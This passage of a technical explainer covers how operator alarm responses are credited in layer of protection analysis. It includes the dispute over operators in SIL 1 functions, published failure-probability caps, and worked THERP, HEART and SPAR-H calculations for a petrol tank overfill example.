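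Bridges and colleagues set aside 10 minutes for a decision, although they think it usually takes less than a minute for the kind of alarm that a site would allow in LOPA. They chose 10 because of data on nuclear control rooms that Swain published in 1983. These suggest that an operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance with 40. For simple processes where the cue is clear and there is little or nothing to diagnose, Bridges and colleagues set aside 5 minutes, which seems to be their own judgement.

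The data are old and come from a different industry, so the 10 minutes is best regarded as a convention. It is useful because it stops an optimistic team from writing "one minute" for every decision. But it isn't especially cautious, because a 10% chance of a wrong diagnosis would by itself account for a PFD of 0.1, before adding the chance of a missed alarm or a jammed valve.

#### The petrol tank

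By this standard, the alarm response at the petrol tank fails. In the Process Safety Leadership Group's worked example, the operator has five minutes, and even a simple decision would take all of that time. The depot could fix this by lowering the alarm by eight centimetres, to 19.64 metres. At full flow that adds two minutes, which might be enough for the operator to notice the alarm and for the valve to close. The depot would lose no working capacity, since the operator normally stops the flow at 19 metres.

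The depot could also replace the assumed times with measured ones. If a response fails on estimated times, Bridges and colleagues let a site validate it by other methods, preferably timed drills.

No such adjustment would help an operator who is supposed to step in after the trip fails. Some plants have an alarm that sounds if the trip valve doesn't close. Kemble points out that by then the trip and the fault detection have used up some of the available time, and that if too little remains for a realistic response, the alarm "serves no useful purpose". The depot's trip acts two minutes before the petrol reaches the rim, so the operator would have less than two minutes to respond. The alarm might still help people get away sooner, but the analyst could not count it as a layer against the overflow.

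### Instructions, training and records

Bridges and colleagues require a troubleshooting guide for every human response layer. The guide starts with any action the operator must take immediately. It then helps the operator decide whether the alarm is real, find the cause, and fix or bypass the problem. Much of this can come straight from the HAZOP record. If the team listed an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide can include a step to make sure the bypass is tightly closed. Many companies now build the guides into the control system, where an operator can open the right one with a single click.

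The training has to reach everyone on every shift who might have to respond, including the people who cover for holidays and illness. When Ellis and Holt watched the chemical delivery in Manchester, the stand-in left out the safety steps.

Bridges and colleagues disagree with organisations that think a procedure and a training programme are enough to justify crediting an operator's response as a protection layer. They want evidence that the operators can complete the response in time. An auditor should then check that evidence, typically after one year and every five years after that.

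IEC 62682 has further requirements for what it calls highly managed alarms, which include any alarm critical to protecting human life. According to Kemble, the plant must test these alarms before putting them into service and periodically afterwards. For each test, it must record the alarm's set point and priority, who did the test and how, and what was done about any failure. Operators need documented training before they take responsibility for the alarm. If the alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the plant normally has to replace it with a temporary alarm or procedure.

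All this costs money for as long as the plant runs, which is a good reason not to claim dozens of human response layers. It also makes a false claim easier to catch. Chambers says HSE looks for a proper description of the operator's tasks, with references to company procedures, and asks how far anyone can verify it. Many errors in LOPA studies come from wrong assumptions about what operators do, which a team can easily make if it works at a desk and never finds out how operators carry out the tasks.

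### A yes-or-no tool for tank overfill

UKPIA, the trade association of the British oil refiners, turned tests like these into a questionnaire that a site can use to judge whether an operator is fit to form part of a SIL 1 function that protects a tank from overfilling. UKPIA commissioned a consultancy, Human Reliability Associates, to review the questionnaire. *An Independent Evaluation of the UK Process Industry Gap Analysis Tool*, a 2012 conference paper by Embrey and Henderson, describes the review and the resulting version of the questionnaire, a spreadsheet of 49 yes-or-no questions.

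The questions begin with preconditions that keep the operator's task very simple:

- The operator can start the protective action from a control panel, for instance with a push button.
- Someone has specified the action in advance, and it should be a single one, such as stopping the flow into the tank.
- The operator doesn't need to ask anyone what the alarm means or what to do.
- The operator doesn't need any further information or diagnosis before acting.

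The tool allows up to five alternative actions. When there are alternatives, the operator should, where feasible, have a checklist at the panel that gives the right action for each condition, and should have trained with it.

The depot's operator could meet these conditions by closing the inlet valve from the console. Telephoning the refinery would not qualify, because it depends on another person.

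The remaining questions cover each step from the alarm's sensor to the valve. Some are about the hardware, but most are about the operator. Will somebody always be near the panel, even during breaks? Does this alarm stand out from less important ones? Do operators ever run the tank above its highest ordinary alarm level, which would leave them less time to respond? Another question is whether operators feel free to act even if it would seriously disrupt production. A depot with excellent instruments and procedures could still fail on that question if the last person to stop a delivery got into trouble for it.

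The preconditions are stricter than the rules Bridges and colleagues apply, since their guides let the operator check whether an alarm is real. The stricter approach seems right for an overfilling tank, because an unnecessary stop causes some delay at the depot, while checking takes time the operator doesn't have.

Embrey and Henderson conclude that the tool covers the relevant conditions comprehensively. They checked it against published lists of factors that affect human performance, then showed it to experienced staff at two refineries, who suggested no additions. This is reasonable support but not a strong test, because people who have just read a long list may struggle to think of what is missing. The reviewers had also restructured the tool themselves by then.

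Nobody had shown how the answers relate to the failure rate. Answering yes to every question indicates good conditions for a low PFD, but the tool doesn't calculate the PFD, and a site with a few negative answers might still be within SIL 1. Embrey and Henderson tried to derive PFDs from operators' own judgements, got inconsistent results, and recommended collecting data from simulators and working plants.

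### Can a person be part of a SIL 1 function?

UKPIA's tool is based on the assumption that a person can be part of a SIL 1 function, which some engineers deny. Derbyshire rejected the whole idea in *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 component*, a set of slides replying to Embrey and Henderson. Derbyshire worked for Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that certifies and advises on industrial safety.

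The argument depends on the definition of a safety instrumented system, which IEC 61511 describes as made up of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. A logic solver is the device, often a small computer, that receives the sensor's signal and determines whether action is needed. In an ordinary trip, it signals the valve to close. An operator who hears an alarm and presses a button is doing the logic solver's job.

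Derbyshire argues that no functional safety standard lets a person replace any of the three elements, because such a system is meant to make the process safe autonomously. People may repair it, bypass it or receive messages from it, but they can't be part of the protective function. An operator's response may still count in LOPA as another means of risk reduction if it is independent. Derbyshire thinks calling it SIL 1 risks giving the industry a "false sense of security".

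The argument has some merit, because a SIL rating suggests engineered and tested hardware, and a manager who sees "SIL 1" in a table may not realise that it depends on somebody being at the panel. But a note from the 2004 text, quoted in Derbyshire's own slides, counts against it as a reading of the standard. When "a human action is a part of" a safety instrumented system, the designer must specify the availability and reliability of the operator's action and include them in the performance calculations. It is hard to see why the committee would have written that if a person could never be part of the system. A 2012 draft of the next edition changed "action" to "interaction", which fits Derbyshire's argument better, but kept the instruction to include the operator's reliability in the calculation.

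HSE takes the opposite view from Derbyshire. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which it updated in December 2020, tells inspectors that BS EN 61511, the British version of the standard, "does allow an operator as part of a SIS" (a safety instrumented system). HSE divides safety alarms that need an operator's response into two classes:

| Class | PFD of the whole function | Risk reduction | Status |
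|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | 0.1 or more | Up to 10 times | Below SIL 1 |
| Safety instrumented alarm function | Less than 0.1 | More than 10 times | A safety instrumented system, under BS EN 61511 |

The boundary is at 0.1 because SIL 1 begins there. HSE explains in its guidance on low-integrity systems that, below SIL 1, only the parts of the standard that determine what level a function needs apply in practice. Alarms in both classes need the extra testing, training and documentation of highly managed alarms.

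The current edition of IEC 61511 contains wording that each side can cite. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2026), now sells Part 1 in its 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. In the introduction to that text, IEC (2017) states that a safety instrumented system includes all the devices needed for each function, from sensor to final element. This slightly supports Derbyshire, because a person is not a device, but saying that the system includes these devices doesn't exclude people. In the scope of the same edition, IEC requires the design to take human factors into account but places no direct requirements on "the individual operator or maintenance person". Derbyshire relied on similar wording, but the phrase also covers maintenance technicians, and the system's reliability clearly depends on them.

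HSE's interpretation therefore seems the better one, and British sites have a practical reason to follow it because HSE's inspectors use this guidance. But the engineers who write the standard still disagree. Kenexis, an American consultancy, describes a "long-running committee feud" over whether an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button is a safety instrumented function. Its president, Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the American committee since 1994, sides with Derbyshire and holds that a function with no automatic loop isn't one. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is also under revision. IEC lists a clarification on human factors among the changes to the standard's scope, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the revision.

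The dispute matters less for LOPA than it might seem, because both sides let an analyst count an independent operator's response as a layer. It matters when a company needs a SIL 1 function and would like to use an alarm instead of buying an automatic trip. Then the whole chain has to achieve a PFD below 0.1, including the hardware. Suppose the sensor and the valve each have a PFD of 0.02 and the operator fails one time in ten. The chain works only if all three work, so its PFD is

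$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.14$$

This falls short of SIL 1, which the same hardware could reach only if the operator failed no more than about 6 times in 100. Bridges and colleagues don't let an analyst claim a failure probability below 0.1 for a human response in LOPA, so under their limit an alarm response could never qualify for HSE's higher class, whichever side is right about the standard.

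## Assigning failure rates to people in LOPA

An operator's response that passes the tests for a protection layer still needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Almost everyone uses 0.1, but people mean different things by it. Some mean the chance that the operator fails, and others mean the chance that anything fails between the sensor and the valve. The figure may also be either a typical value or the lowest PFD that an analyst is allowed to claim.

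### Values for an operator's response

HSE assumes by default that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly once in ten demands, a PFD of 0.1. If a company takes exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and keeps them under review, HSE thinks a PFD of 0.01 may be achievable, but nothing better. Both figures cover only the operator, and HSE expects the alarm equipment to be reliable enough to match.

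In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the Process Safety Leadership Group sets 0.1 as the lowest PFD that an analyst may use for the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together, unless the company builds and manages them as a safety instrumented function. This limit applies even when individual parts have lower PFDs. The Group suggests a higher figure if the operators would be short of time. Meeting SIL 1 requires, among other things, that a specialist estimate how often the operator would fail to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response or carry it out.

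The Group also rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator. HSE's own figures rule it out too, because if the best operator fails once in a hundred demands and the equipment sometimes fails as well, the PFD of the whole function must be above 0.01, which puts it in SIL 1 at best. Even so, HSE's guidance on control systems mentions both SIL 1 and SIL 2 for alarm systems that include an operator.

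#### Response times in American practice

American practice ties the operator's assumed probability of failure to the time available. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, describes the norm in basic LOPA, the simple form of the method that the CCPS published in 2001. An analyst may use 0.1 if the process safety time is at least 20 minutes and the operator can finish the response within it. Some organisations allow the operator only half the process safety time, or 10 minutes in this case. Basic LOPA normally doesn't allow a value of 0.01. Specialists often use it when the operator has more than 40 minutes to respond, but only after a human reliability analysis, which is a detailed estimate of how often people would fail at the task.

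The 2015 CCPS guideline also included the requirement to finish within half the time, at least in draft. Bridges, who was writing it at the time, says the half was chosen arbitrarily and has no statistical basis that he knows of. The requirement gives a sensible margin, but meeting it doesn't show that the operator will succeed nine times out of ten.

By 2026, Bridges and colleagues treated 0.1 as both the default and the cap for a human response layer. An analyst can use it without further calculation only if all four of these statements are false:

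- The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator must respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response involves several people.
- Nothing tells the operator whether the action is working.

If any statement is true, the site has to calculate the PFD or measure it in drills. The alarm at the petrol tank leaves the operator five minutes before the trip acts, so the depot can't just assume a PFD of 0.1. It could lower the alarm to 19.32 metres, which would leave 15 minutes at full flow and still be above the 19 metres at which the operator normally stops filling.

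Bridges and colleagues say that much of their advice on checking these values was cut from the 2015 CCPS guideline before publication. Companies therefore had a published basis for crediting operators, but much less guidance on checking whether their own operators deserved the credit.

#### The example values in IEC 61511-3

The November 2000 draft annex to IEC 61511-3, which Frederickson reproduces, lists typical PFDs of 0.1 for an operator's response to alarms, 0.01 for a trained person under no stress, and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. The annex is "informative", meaning that it illustrates the method and sets no requirements.

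The choice of row can change the PFD fivefold or more. An operator who hears that a petrol tank is about to overflow is responding to an alarm, which gives a PFD of 0.1, but is probably also under stress, which gives at least 0.5. In the annex's worked example, a team settles on 0.1 for an alarm response because an operator is always present in the control room. The operator's presence is a reason to expect somebody to hear the alarm, but it is little evidence that the person will do the right thing.

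| Source | PFD | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 0.1 | Operator only | Default |
| HSE | 0.01 | Operator only, with exceptional care | Cap |
| *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* | 0.1 | Whole alarm function, if below SIL 1 | Cap |
| Bridges | 0.1 | Response within a process safety time of 20 minutes or more | Default and cap in basic LOPA |
| Bridges | 0.01 | Response time over 40 minutes | Only after a human reliability analysis |
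| Bridges and colleagues | 0.1 | Whole human response layer | Default after screening, and cap |
| Draft IEC 61511-3, in Frederickson | 0.1, 0.01, or 0.5 to 1.0 | Alarm response, trained person without stress, person under stress | Illustration |

### Errors that start an accident

The petrol transfer took place weekly, with a dangerous error once in a hundred fills, so the initiating frequency was 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 a year.

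The Process Safety Leadership Group points out that it is a mistake to then multiply this by the fraction of the year in which the tank is filling. Some analysts do so because the tank can't overflow at other times, but the calculation already accounts for that by counting the 52 fills, which are the only times the operator can make the error. If each fill lasts eight hours, the tank is filling for about 5% of the year, and the extra factor would reduce 0.52 to about 0.026, which is twenty times too low.

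The factor can be legitimate for equipment. A gauge may stick at any time, and if somebody reliably checks it before each fill, only the failures during filling matter. But Bridges and colleagues advise against using such factors even for equipment, because analysts almost always get them wrong.

#### Error rates for written procedures

For the error probability itself, Bridges reproduces values from a handbook written mainly by Alan Swain for American nuclear power stations. They give the chance that a person leaves out one item of a written procedure:

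| How the person uses the procedure | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item correctly | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Has no tick boxes, or misuses them | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Should use the procedure but doesn't | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These are rates per item, so they add up over a long task. A start-up procedure often has more than 50 steps. At 0.003 a step, the chance of leaving out at least one step in 50 is

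$$1 - 0.997^{50} \approx 0.14$$

Most omissions won't be dangerous, and the analyst counts only the steps that could start the accident in question. For a single critical step in a start-up that happens once a year or less, Bridges raises the value from 0.003 to 0.005 because the operators get little practice. Bridges then rounds it up to 0.01 because few chemical plants, if any, provide the good conditions that the handbook values assume.

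#### The floor of one error a year

Bridges also describes a site that counted its operators' errors. Over six years, the operators started up four units a total of 17 times, using procedures of 46 to 71 steps, and the site recorded seven errors. Four of them could have led to a known accident sequence. The seven errors work out to 0.0071 per step, and the four to 0.17 a year for each unit. For basic LOPA, Bridges rounds the 0.17 up to 1 a year and applies it to these procedures and similar ones at the same site.

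Rounding up to the next power of ten in this way gives frequent tasks a rate of at least one error a year. This applies when the error probability is about 0.01 and people do the task more than ten times a year, because they then make more than 0.1 errors a year. The weekly petrol transfer's rate therefore rises from 0.52 to 1, while the critical step in a yearly start-up stays at 0.01. A daily task with the same error probability would produce 3.65 errors a year even before rounding.

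In *Improving Human Factors Review in PHA and LOPA* (2017), Bridges accepts that practice makes each attempt at a task more reliable, but notes that doing it often also gives people more opportunities to fail, and that the two effects can cancel out completely. Operators may therefore still make many errors in a task they do every day or every week, even though people usually expect them to become highly skilled and seldom get it wrong.

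The ordinary LOPA multiplication stops working when errors are very frequent. Bridges and colleagues say that a layer is in high demand when demands on it are more than twice as frequent as its tests. The analyst should then replace the initiating frequency with the layer's failure rate, which is twice its PFD divided by the test interval, and not multiply by the PFD again. Suppose operators cause 3.65 demands a year on a trip that has a PFD of 0.01 and a yearly test. Simple multiplication gives 0.0365 overflows a year, while the corrected calculation gives 2 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.02. The simple method overstates the risk here, and the depot might spend money on protection it doesn't need.

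### Limits on claims for the control system

The operator who runs the transfer is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), which has separate limits on what an analyst can claim. Unless the company designs and operates the BPCS to BS EN 61511, the analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 an hour. That is 0.088 a year, or about one failure every eleven years. The depot gauge sticks once in ten years, which is slightly above this minimum rate and therefore permitted.

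The Process Safety Leadership Group applies this limit of 0.088 failures a year to everything that controls the level, including the people. If the tank is filled 52 times a year and the gauge never fails, the limit corresponds to an operator error probability of 0.0017 per fill, or about one fill in 600. A depot whose LOPA assumes a lower rate of dangerous operator error is claiming more than the standard allows.

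The limit applies even to a system with a good record, because it is meant to distinguish systems that a company manages to the standard from those that it doesn't. Engineers may, for instance, make a small change to the software of an ordinary control system without the checks that a safety system would get, and past performance is then a poor guide to future reliability.

When the BPCS serves as a protection layer, the analyst may claim a risk reduction of at most 10, which is a PFD of 0.1. The same cap applies to an operator's response if the alarm sounds through the BPCS. How often the BPCS may appear in a scenario depends on the cause:

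- If a failure of the BPCS started the sequence, the simplest rule gives the system no credit at all. A less strict rule allows one layer, such as an alarm, if the analyst can show that it is sufficiently independent of the part that failed.
- If something else started the sequence, the BPCS may provide up to two layers, such as a control function and an alarm, again with enough independence between them.

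Two functions that share the control system's computer need separate sensors and valves, and normally separate input and output cards. Even then, if both depend on the same operator, one human error can defeat both.

Many depots also have software that helps the operator, for example by sounding a reminder near the planned stopping time or detecting a gauge that has stopped moving. The Group doesn't count these aids as protection layers, because they normally rely on the operator who is already controlling the transfer. An analyst may use them to justify a lower error probability for that operator. But the Group warns that operators can come to depend on the reminder to know when to act, and then no longer provide an additional check on it.

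### The alarm and the operator together

The chain calculation that gave 0.14 for good hardware gives a worse result if the alarm equipment, including the valve, has a PFD of 0.1, the same as the operator:

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$$

Out of 100 demands, the equipment fails in 10, and the operator fails in 9 of the remaining 90. The combined probability of failure is therefore 0.19, nearly twice the usual 0.1.

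An alarm and the person who answers it are parts of one layer, which fails if either of them fails, so multiplying the two figures to get 0.01 would be badly wrong. Multiplying PFDs is right for two layers that can each stop the accident alone, because then both have to fail.

Better equipment alone can't improve this layer much. With equipment at 0.01 and the operator still at 0.1, the PFD is 0.109, just above the usual limit. The whole response would reach 0.1 if the equipment and the operator each had a PFD of about 0.05. Bridges expects roughly that PFD for an operator's response when all the conditions that affect human performance are as good as they can be.

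The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts PFDs above 0.1 for an alarm response, so an analyst following its rules can use 0.19 in the calculation, whereas Bridges and colleagues would leave the response out. The Group's approach seems better as an estimate, since a response that works four times out of five does prevent accidents. However, leaving it out gives a company a stronger reason to improve the response.

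### How the human credit determines the trip

These differences affect what the depot has to buy. Suppose the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year, and the company will now tolerate only 0.00005 overflows a year, half as many as before. The automatic trip has to make up whatever the other layers don't provide:

$$PFD_{trip} = \frac{0.00005}{0.1 \times PFD_{human}}$$

An optimistic team credits the operator twice, once for noticing a problem and once for answering the alarm, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. A more careful team credits a single alarm response, with a PFD of 0.19. A third team gives the response no credit because it fails one of the tests.

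| Human credit | Demands on the trip per year | PFD needed | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers at 0.1 each | 0.001 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| One alarm response at 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0026 | SIL 2 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |

Only the assumption about people differs between the rows, and it moves the trip across three integrity levels for the same tank, gauge and target. A SIL 3 function usually needs duplicated sensors and valves and much more testing than a SIL 1 function, so there is a strong financial reason to assume the operator is reliable.

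The optimistic team's answer isn't valid, because it counts the same person as two layers. Bridges and colleagues don't let an analyst count any work group more than once in a scenario. If the depot installs the SIL 1 trip anyway, and the alarm response really has a PFD of 0.19, the tank will overflow 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.00095 times a year, which is 19 times the target. If the operator doesn't help at all, the overflow frequency will be 100 times the target.

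Using 0.1 for the whole alarm response instead of the careful team's 0.19 would make less difference. The trip would need a PFD of 0.005, which is still SIL 2. In this example, the number of human layers the team counts matters more than the exact PFD it gives them.

So far the calculation covers only the stuck gauge. The operator's own errors add 0.52 demands a year, with no credit for the alarm response. Adding the careful team's 0.019 brings the total to about 0.54, so the trip would need a PFD of 0.000093, which is beyond SIL 3. The parent standard, IEC 61508, defines a SIL 4, but Bridges doesn't believe that a plant can maintain it, because people make too many errors when they test the equipment. With this target, a better trip is no longer a realistic alternative to reducing the errors or having somebody else respond to the alarm.

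### Why the values are so coarse

The main defence of using figures as rough as 0.1 to choose between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is that nobody has better ones. Bridges and colleagues estimate that any value in a LOPA could be ten times too high or too low. If a PFD averages 0.008 but ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, they would report it as 0.01 with an uncertainty of one power of ten. Writing 0.008 suggests a precision that the data don't have.

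Bridges and colleagues think the errors are more likely to be in the same direction than to cancel out, because the same managers are responsible for the maintenance, the training and the procedures. A plant with careless maintenance may well have poor alarm drills too.

They support this with a comparison from nuclear power. Operators seeking a licence had to show that a core meltdown would happen no more than once in a million years per reactor, and their calculations met that limit. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is more than 500 times the calculated rate. They also count three unpublished ones, which are hard to check. The comparison is rough, because it combines reactors of different designs in different countries and under different regulators, but it is still a reason to distrust very small calculated frequencies. Bridges and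 colleagues regard any result below 0.0001 a year as meaningless, and on that view the depot's target of 0.00005 is too low for LOPA to confirm.

Caps limit the damage from an analyst's wrong assumption. If a team could claim a failure probability of 0.001 for an excellent operator, it might decide not to install a trip, and nobody would find out for years that the claim was wrong. With a cap of 0.1, a valid human layer can reduce the calculated accident frequency by at most a factor of ten.

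Fixed values also make studies more consistent. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, report that LOPA teams often find it difficult to judge how much credit an operator's response deserves. Dow Chemical, where both worked, developed an assessment method to help its teams. A company without such a method can at least use fixed values to prevent two teams from assigning 0.5 and 0.01 to the same response.

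### What a flat 0.1 hides

One objection is that operators at different sites or on different shifts fail at different rates. Bridges estimates that poor control of a single factor, such as fatigue or display design, can multiply human error by 3 to 50. Fatigue alone may multiply errors by up to 20. These multipliers are rough, but even the lower ones are large enough to matter.

Take two depots that both enter 0.1 for the alarm response and both buy a trip with a PFD of 0.005. At one, the operators are rested and well drilled, and the response has a true PFD of 0.05. The other runs long shifts with confusing screens, and its true PFD is 0.5. With a gauge that sticks 0.1 times a year, the overflow frequencies are

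$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.005 = 0.000025 \text{ per year}$$

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.00025 \text{ per year}$$

The two depots have identical LOPA records, but the better one has half as many overflows as the target allows and the worse one has five times as many.

The cap doesn't help here, because it only stops a good site from claiming too much, and a poor site can still claim 0.1 unless somebody checks. Bridges and colleagues call this a major problem in practice, because companies pick values from a published list without validating them or doing the work needed to sustain them. A site's claim of 0.1 is credible only to the extent that it has evidence its own operators achieve that rate.

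A flat value also gives good sites little reason to improve. A depot that pays for more drills and clearer displays, and cuts its PFD from 0.1 to 0.03, will have fewer accidents but the same LOPA result. It would have to commission a detailed analysis and meet the requirements for SIL 1 before the improvement showed in the calculation.

Bridges and colleagues advise companies to trust LOPA's comparisons between options more than its absolute numbers. Comparisons are reliable for two trips on the same tank, since an error in the operator's failure rate affects both options equally, but less reliable for choosing between buying a trip and relying on the operator. That result depends directly on the operator's failure rate, which is the value most likely to be wrong.

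## Calculating an error probability for a specific task

A company that doubts 0.1 is right for its own operators can calculate a figure for them with human reliability analysis, which accounts for the time they have and their training, instructions and equipment. Most of the methods come from nuclear power, and process-safety specialists have borrowed or adapted them.

### When a default value is not enough

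An analyst can often use an error probability of 0.1 without calculating one for the specific task. But the petrol tank's alarm gives the operator only five minutes to respond, so it fails the screening that Bridges and colleagues apply before accepting 0.1. A company also has to calculate the probability if it wants to claim fewer than one failure in ten, where the rules allow that.

The usual LOPA error probabilities can be far too high for errors that start an accident. *Human Dependency in Tanker Offloading Operations* (Ellis, 2015) describes a chemical works that received about one tanker a day of each of two liquids. Unloading either liquid into the other's tank would release a toxic gas that could kill people on and off the site. A rounded error probability of 0.01 per delivery would mean about seven such mistakes a year, which is hard to believe for a site with locked valves, separate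 unloading bays and a different hose fitting for each liquid. HSE asked the company to analyse the task and estimate the frequency properly.

A detailed analysis takes time, so it makes sense to check first whether the error matters. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), suggest starting with a deliberately high probability such as 0.5. If the accident is still rare enough, the analyst can stop. At the depot, the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year and the careful team chose a trip with a PFD of 0.0026. If the operator fails half the time, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0026 = 0.00013 times a year. This is more than twice the target of 0.00005, so the operator's probability of failure is worth estimating in detail.

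### From the task to a number

The methods use different tables and formulas but work in much the same way. The analyst breaks the task into steps, preferably after watching people do it, and identifies the errors that could lead to the accident. The analyst then assigns each error a base probability, the error rate for that type of action under ordinary conditions. Ellis used 0.001 for an error in a simple routine operation, such as identifying a tanker's contents at the weighbridge; 0.003 for leaving out an action embedded in a procedure; and 0.1 for a supervisor's failure to spot the operator's mistake.

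The analyst then adjusts the base probability for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make errors more or less likely. Time pressure, fatigue, poor training and confusing displays raise the probability, while plenty of time or an unusually clear display can lower it.

The last step is to allow for recovery, because people notice and correct many of their own errors. If an operator selects the wrong valve once in a hundred attempts and corrects half of those mistakes in time, the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.005. The analyst should be able to say what would alert the operator, such as a valve-position light, and not rely on a general belief that operators are careful.

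### THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest of the widely used methods. Its standard text is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. The handbook also supplied the error rates for written procedures. According to Kelly and Boring, the data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimates.

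An analyst using THERP draws the task as an event tree. At each step the tree splits into a branch for success and a branch for failure, and the analyst looks up the failure probability in one of 27 tables. They then multiply it by a factor from 1 to 10 to account for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. They adjust the probability again if an earlier error makes an error at this step more likely.

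The tables also give an error factor, which expresses the uncertainty in each probability. A probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has a range from 0.0002 to 0.005, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, even before the analyst makes any judgements about the site.

THERP treats diagnosis separately, with a curve that relates the chance of failure to the time available. Bridges and colleagues took the 10 minutes they set aside for a decision from this curve. The curve covers only working out what is wrong, not mistakes in carrying out the right action.

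Suppose the depot's gauge has stuck at 15 metres and the separate alarm sounds. The operator has to notice the alarm, realise that the gauge is wrong and close the inlet valve. The diagnosis gets a failure probability of 0.3 in this example, since the depot allows only five minutes and the curve already gives 0.1 for ten. The other probabilities are also invented, although 0.003 is typical of THERP's values for simple steps. Capital letters stand for failures and small letters for successes:

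| Path | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The operator misses the alarm | 0.01 |
| aB | The operator hears the alarm but trusts the gauge for too long | 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 |
| abCD | The operator makes the right decision, closes the wrong valve and doesn't notice in time | 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.001 |

The three paths add up to a failure probability of about 0.31. Almost all of it comes from the diagnosis, so a better label on the valve would barely lower the total. If the depot instead tells its operators to close the inlet valve whenever this alarm sounds, and the chance of a wrong decision falls to 0.01, the total falls to about 0.02.

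The tree also shows why Kelly and Boring warn against applying THERP to a whole task without modelling its steps. An analyst who thought of the response as "close a valve" and looked up 0.003 would get an error probability a hundred times too low.

### HEART

Drawing trees and searching through tables takes a long time. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1986, is quicker because the analyst can start from a single probability for the whole task. Chambers says HSE is keen to see companies use it together with a task analysis. The formula is

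$$HEP = G \times \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1) \times A_i + 1\right]$$

$G$ is the base error probability for the generic type of task, which the analyst chooses from a short list of descriptions. $E$, taken from a second list, is the largest factor by which a particular bad condition can multiply the error probability. $A$ is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect is present. The bracket equals 1 when $A$ is 0, so the condition changes nothing, and equals $E$ when $A$ is 1.

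HEART gives a base probability of 0.003 for restoring a system to a required state by following a procedure with some checking. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. Suppose a fairly new operator has to do the task in a hurry, and the analyst judges that 0.4 of the time effect and 0.5 of the inexperience effect apply:

$$0.003 \times [(11-1) \times 0.4 + 1] \times [(3-1) \times 0.5 + 1] = 0.003 \times 5 \times 2 = 0.03$$

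In this calculation, giving the operator enough time would cut the error probability from 0.03 to 0.006, while removing the operator's inexperience would cut it only to 0.015. If the site can make only one improvement, it should probably give the operator more time.

The method's weakness is that nobody can measure $A$. An analyst who set it at 0.8 instead of 0.4 for the time effect would get an error probability of 0.054, and one who set it at 0.2 would get 0.018. Both could defend their choice, though the results differ by a factor of three. HEART's tables make the judgement look more exact than it is, so an analyst should record the reasons for each value of $A$ and check how other values change the result.

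### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method that the NRC published in 2005, with probabilities derived from THERP. It reduces THERP's many types of task to two, diagnosis, with a base error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. Diagnosis includes all the thinking, from interpreting a confusing situation to deciding which procedure to follow.

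The analyst multiplies each base probability by values for eight performance-shaping factors. If the operator doesn't have enough time or is unfit for duty, failure is certain. Otherwise the main penalties are these:

| Factor | Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| Stress | High; extreme | 2; 5 | 2; 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate; high | 2; 5 | 2; 5 |
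| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | Poor; incomplete; not available | 5; 20; 50 | 5; 20; 50 |
| Displays and controls | Poor; missing or misleading | 10; 50 | 10; 50 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |

Good conditions earn multipliers below 1. Extra time, for example, divides the probability by 10.

Boring, Park and Ulrich (2019), in *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents*, work through a case based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The drilling crew had to detect a well kick, which is an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. Time was barely adequate and they assumed that everything else was normal, so the probability of failing to detect the kick is

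$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 10 = 0.11$$

The crew then had to close a device that seals the well. Besides the lack of time, Boring and colleagues assumed high stress and moderate complexity, for a combined multiplier of 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Several bad factors together can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction, in which $N$ is the base probability and $M$ the combined multiplier:

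$$HEP = \frac{N \times M}{N \times (M - 1) + 1}$$

This gives 0.288 for the diagnosis and 0.0385 for the action, or 0.33 in total, before any allowance for the crew's earlier failure. Without the correction, the total would be 0.44.

#### Where analysts go wrong

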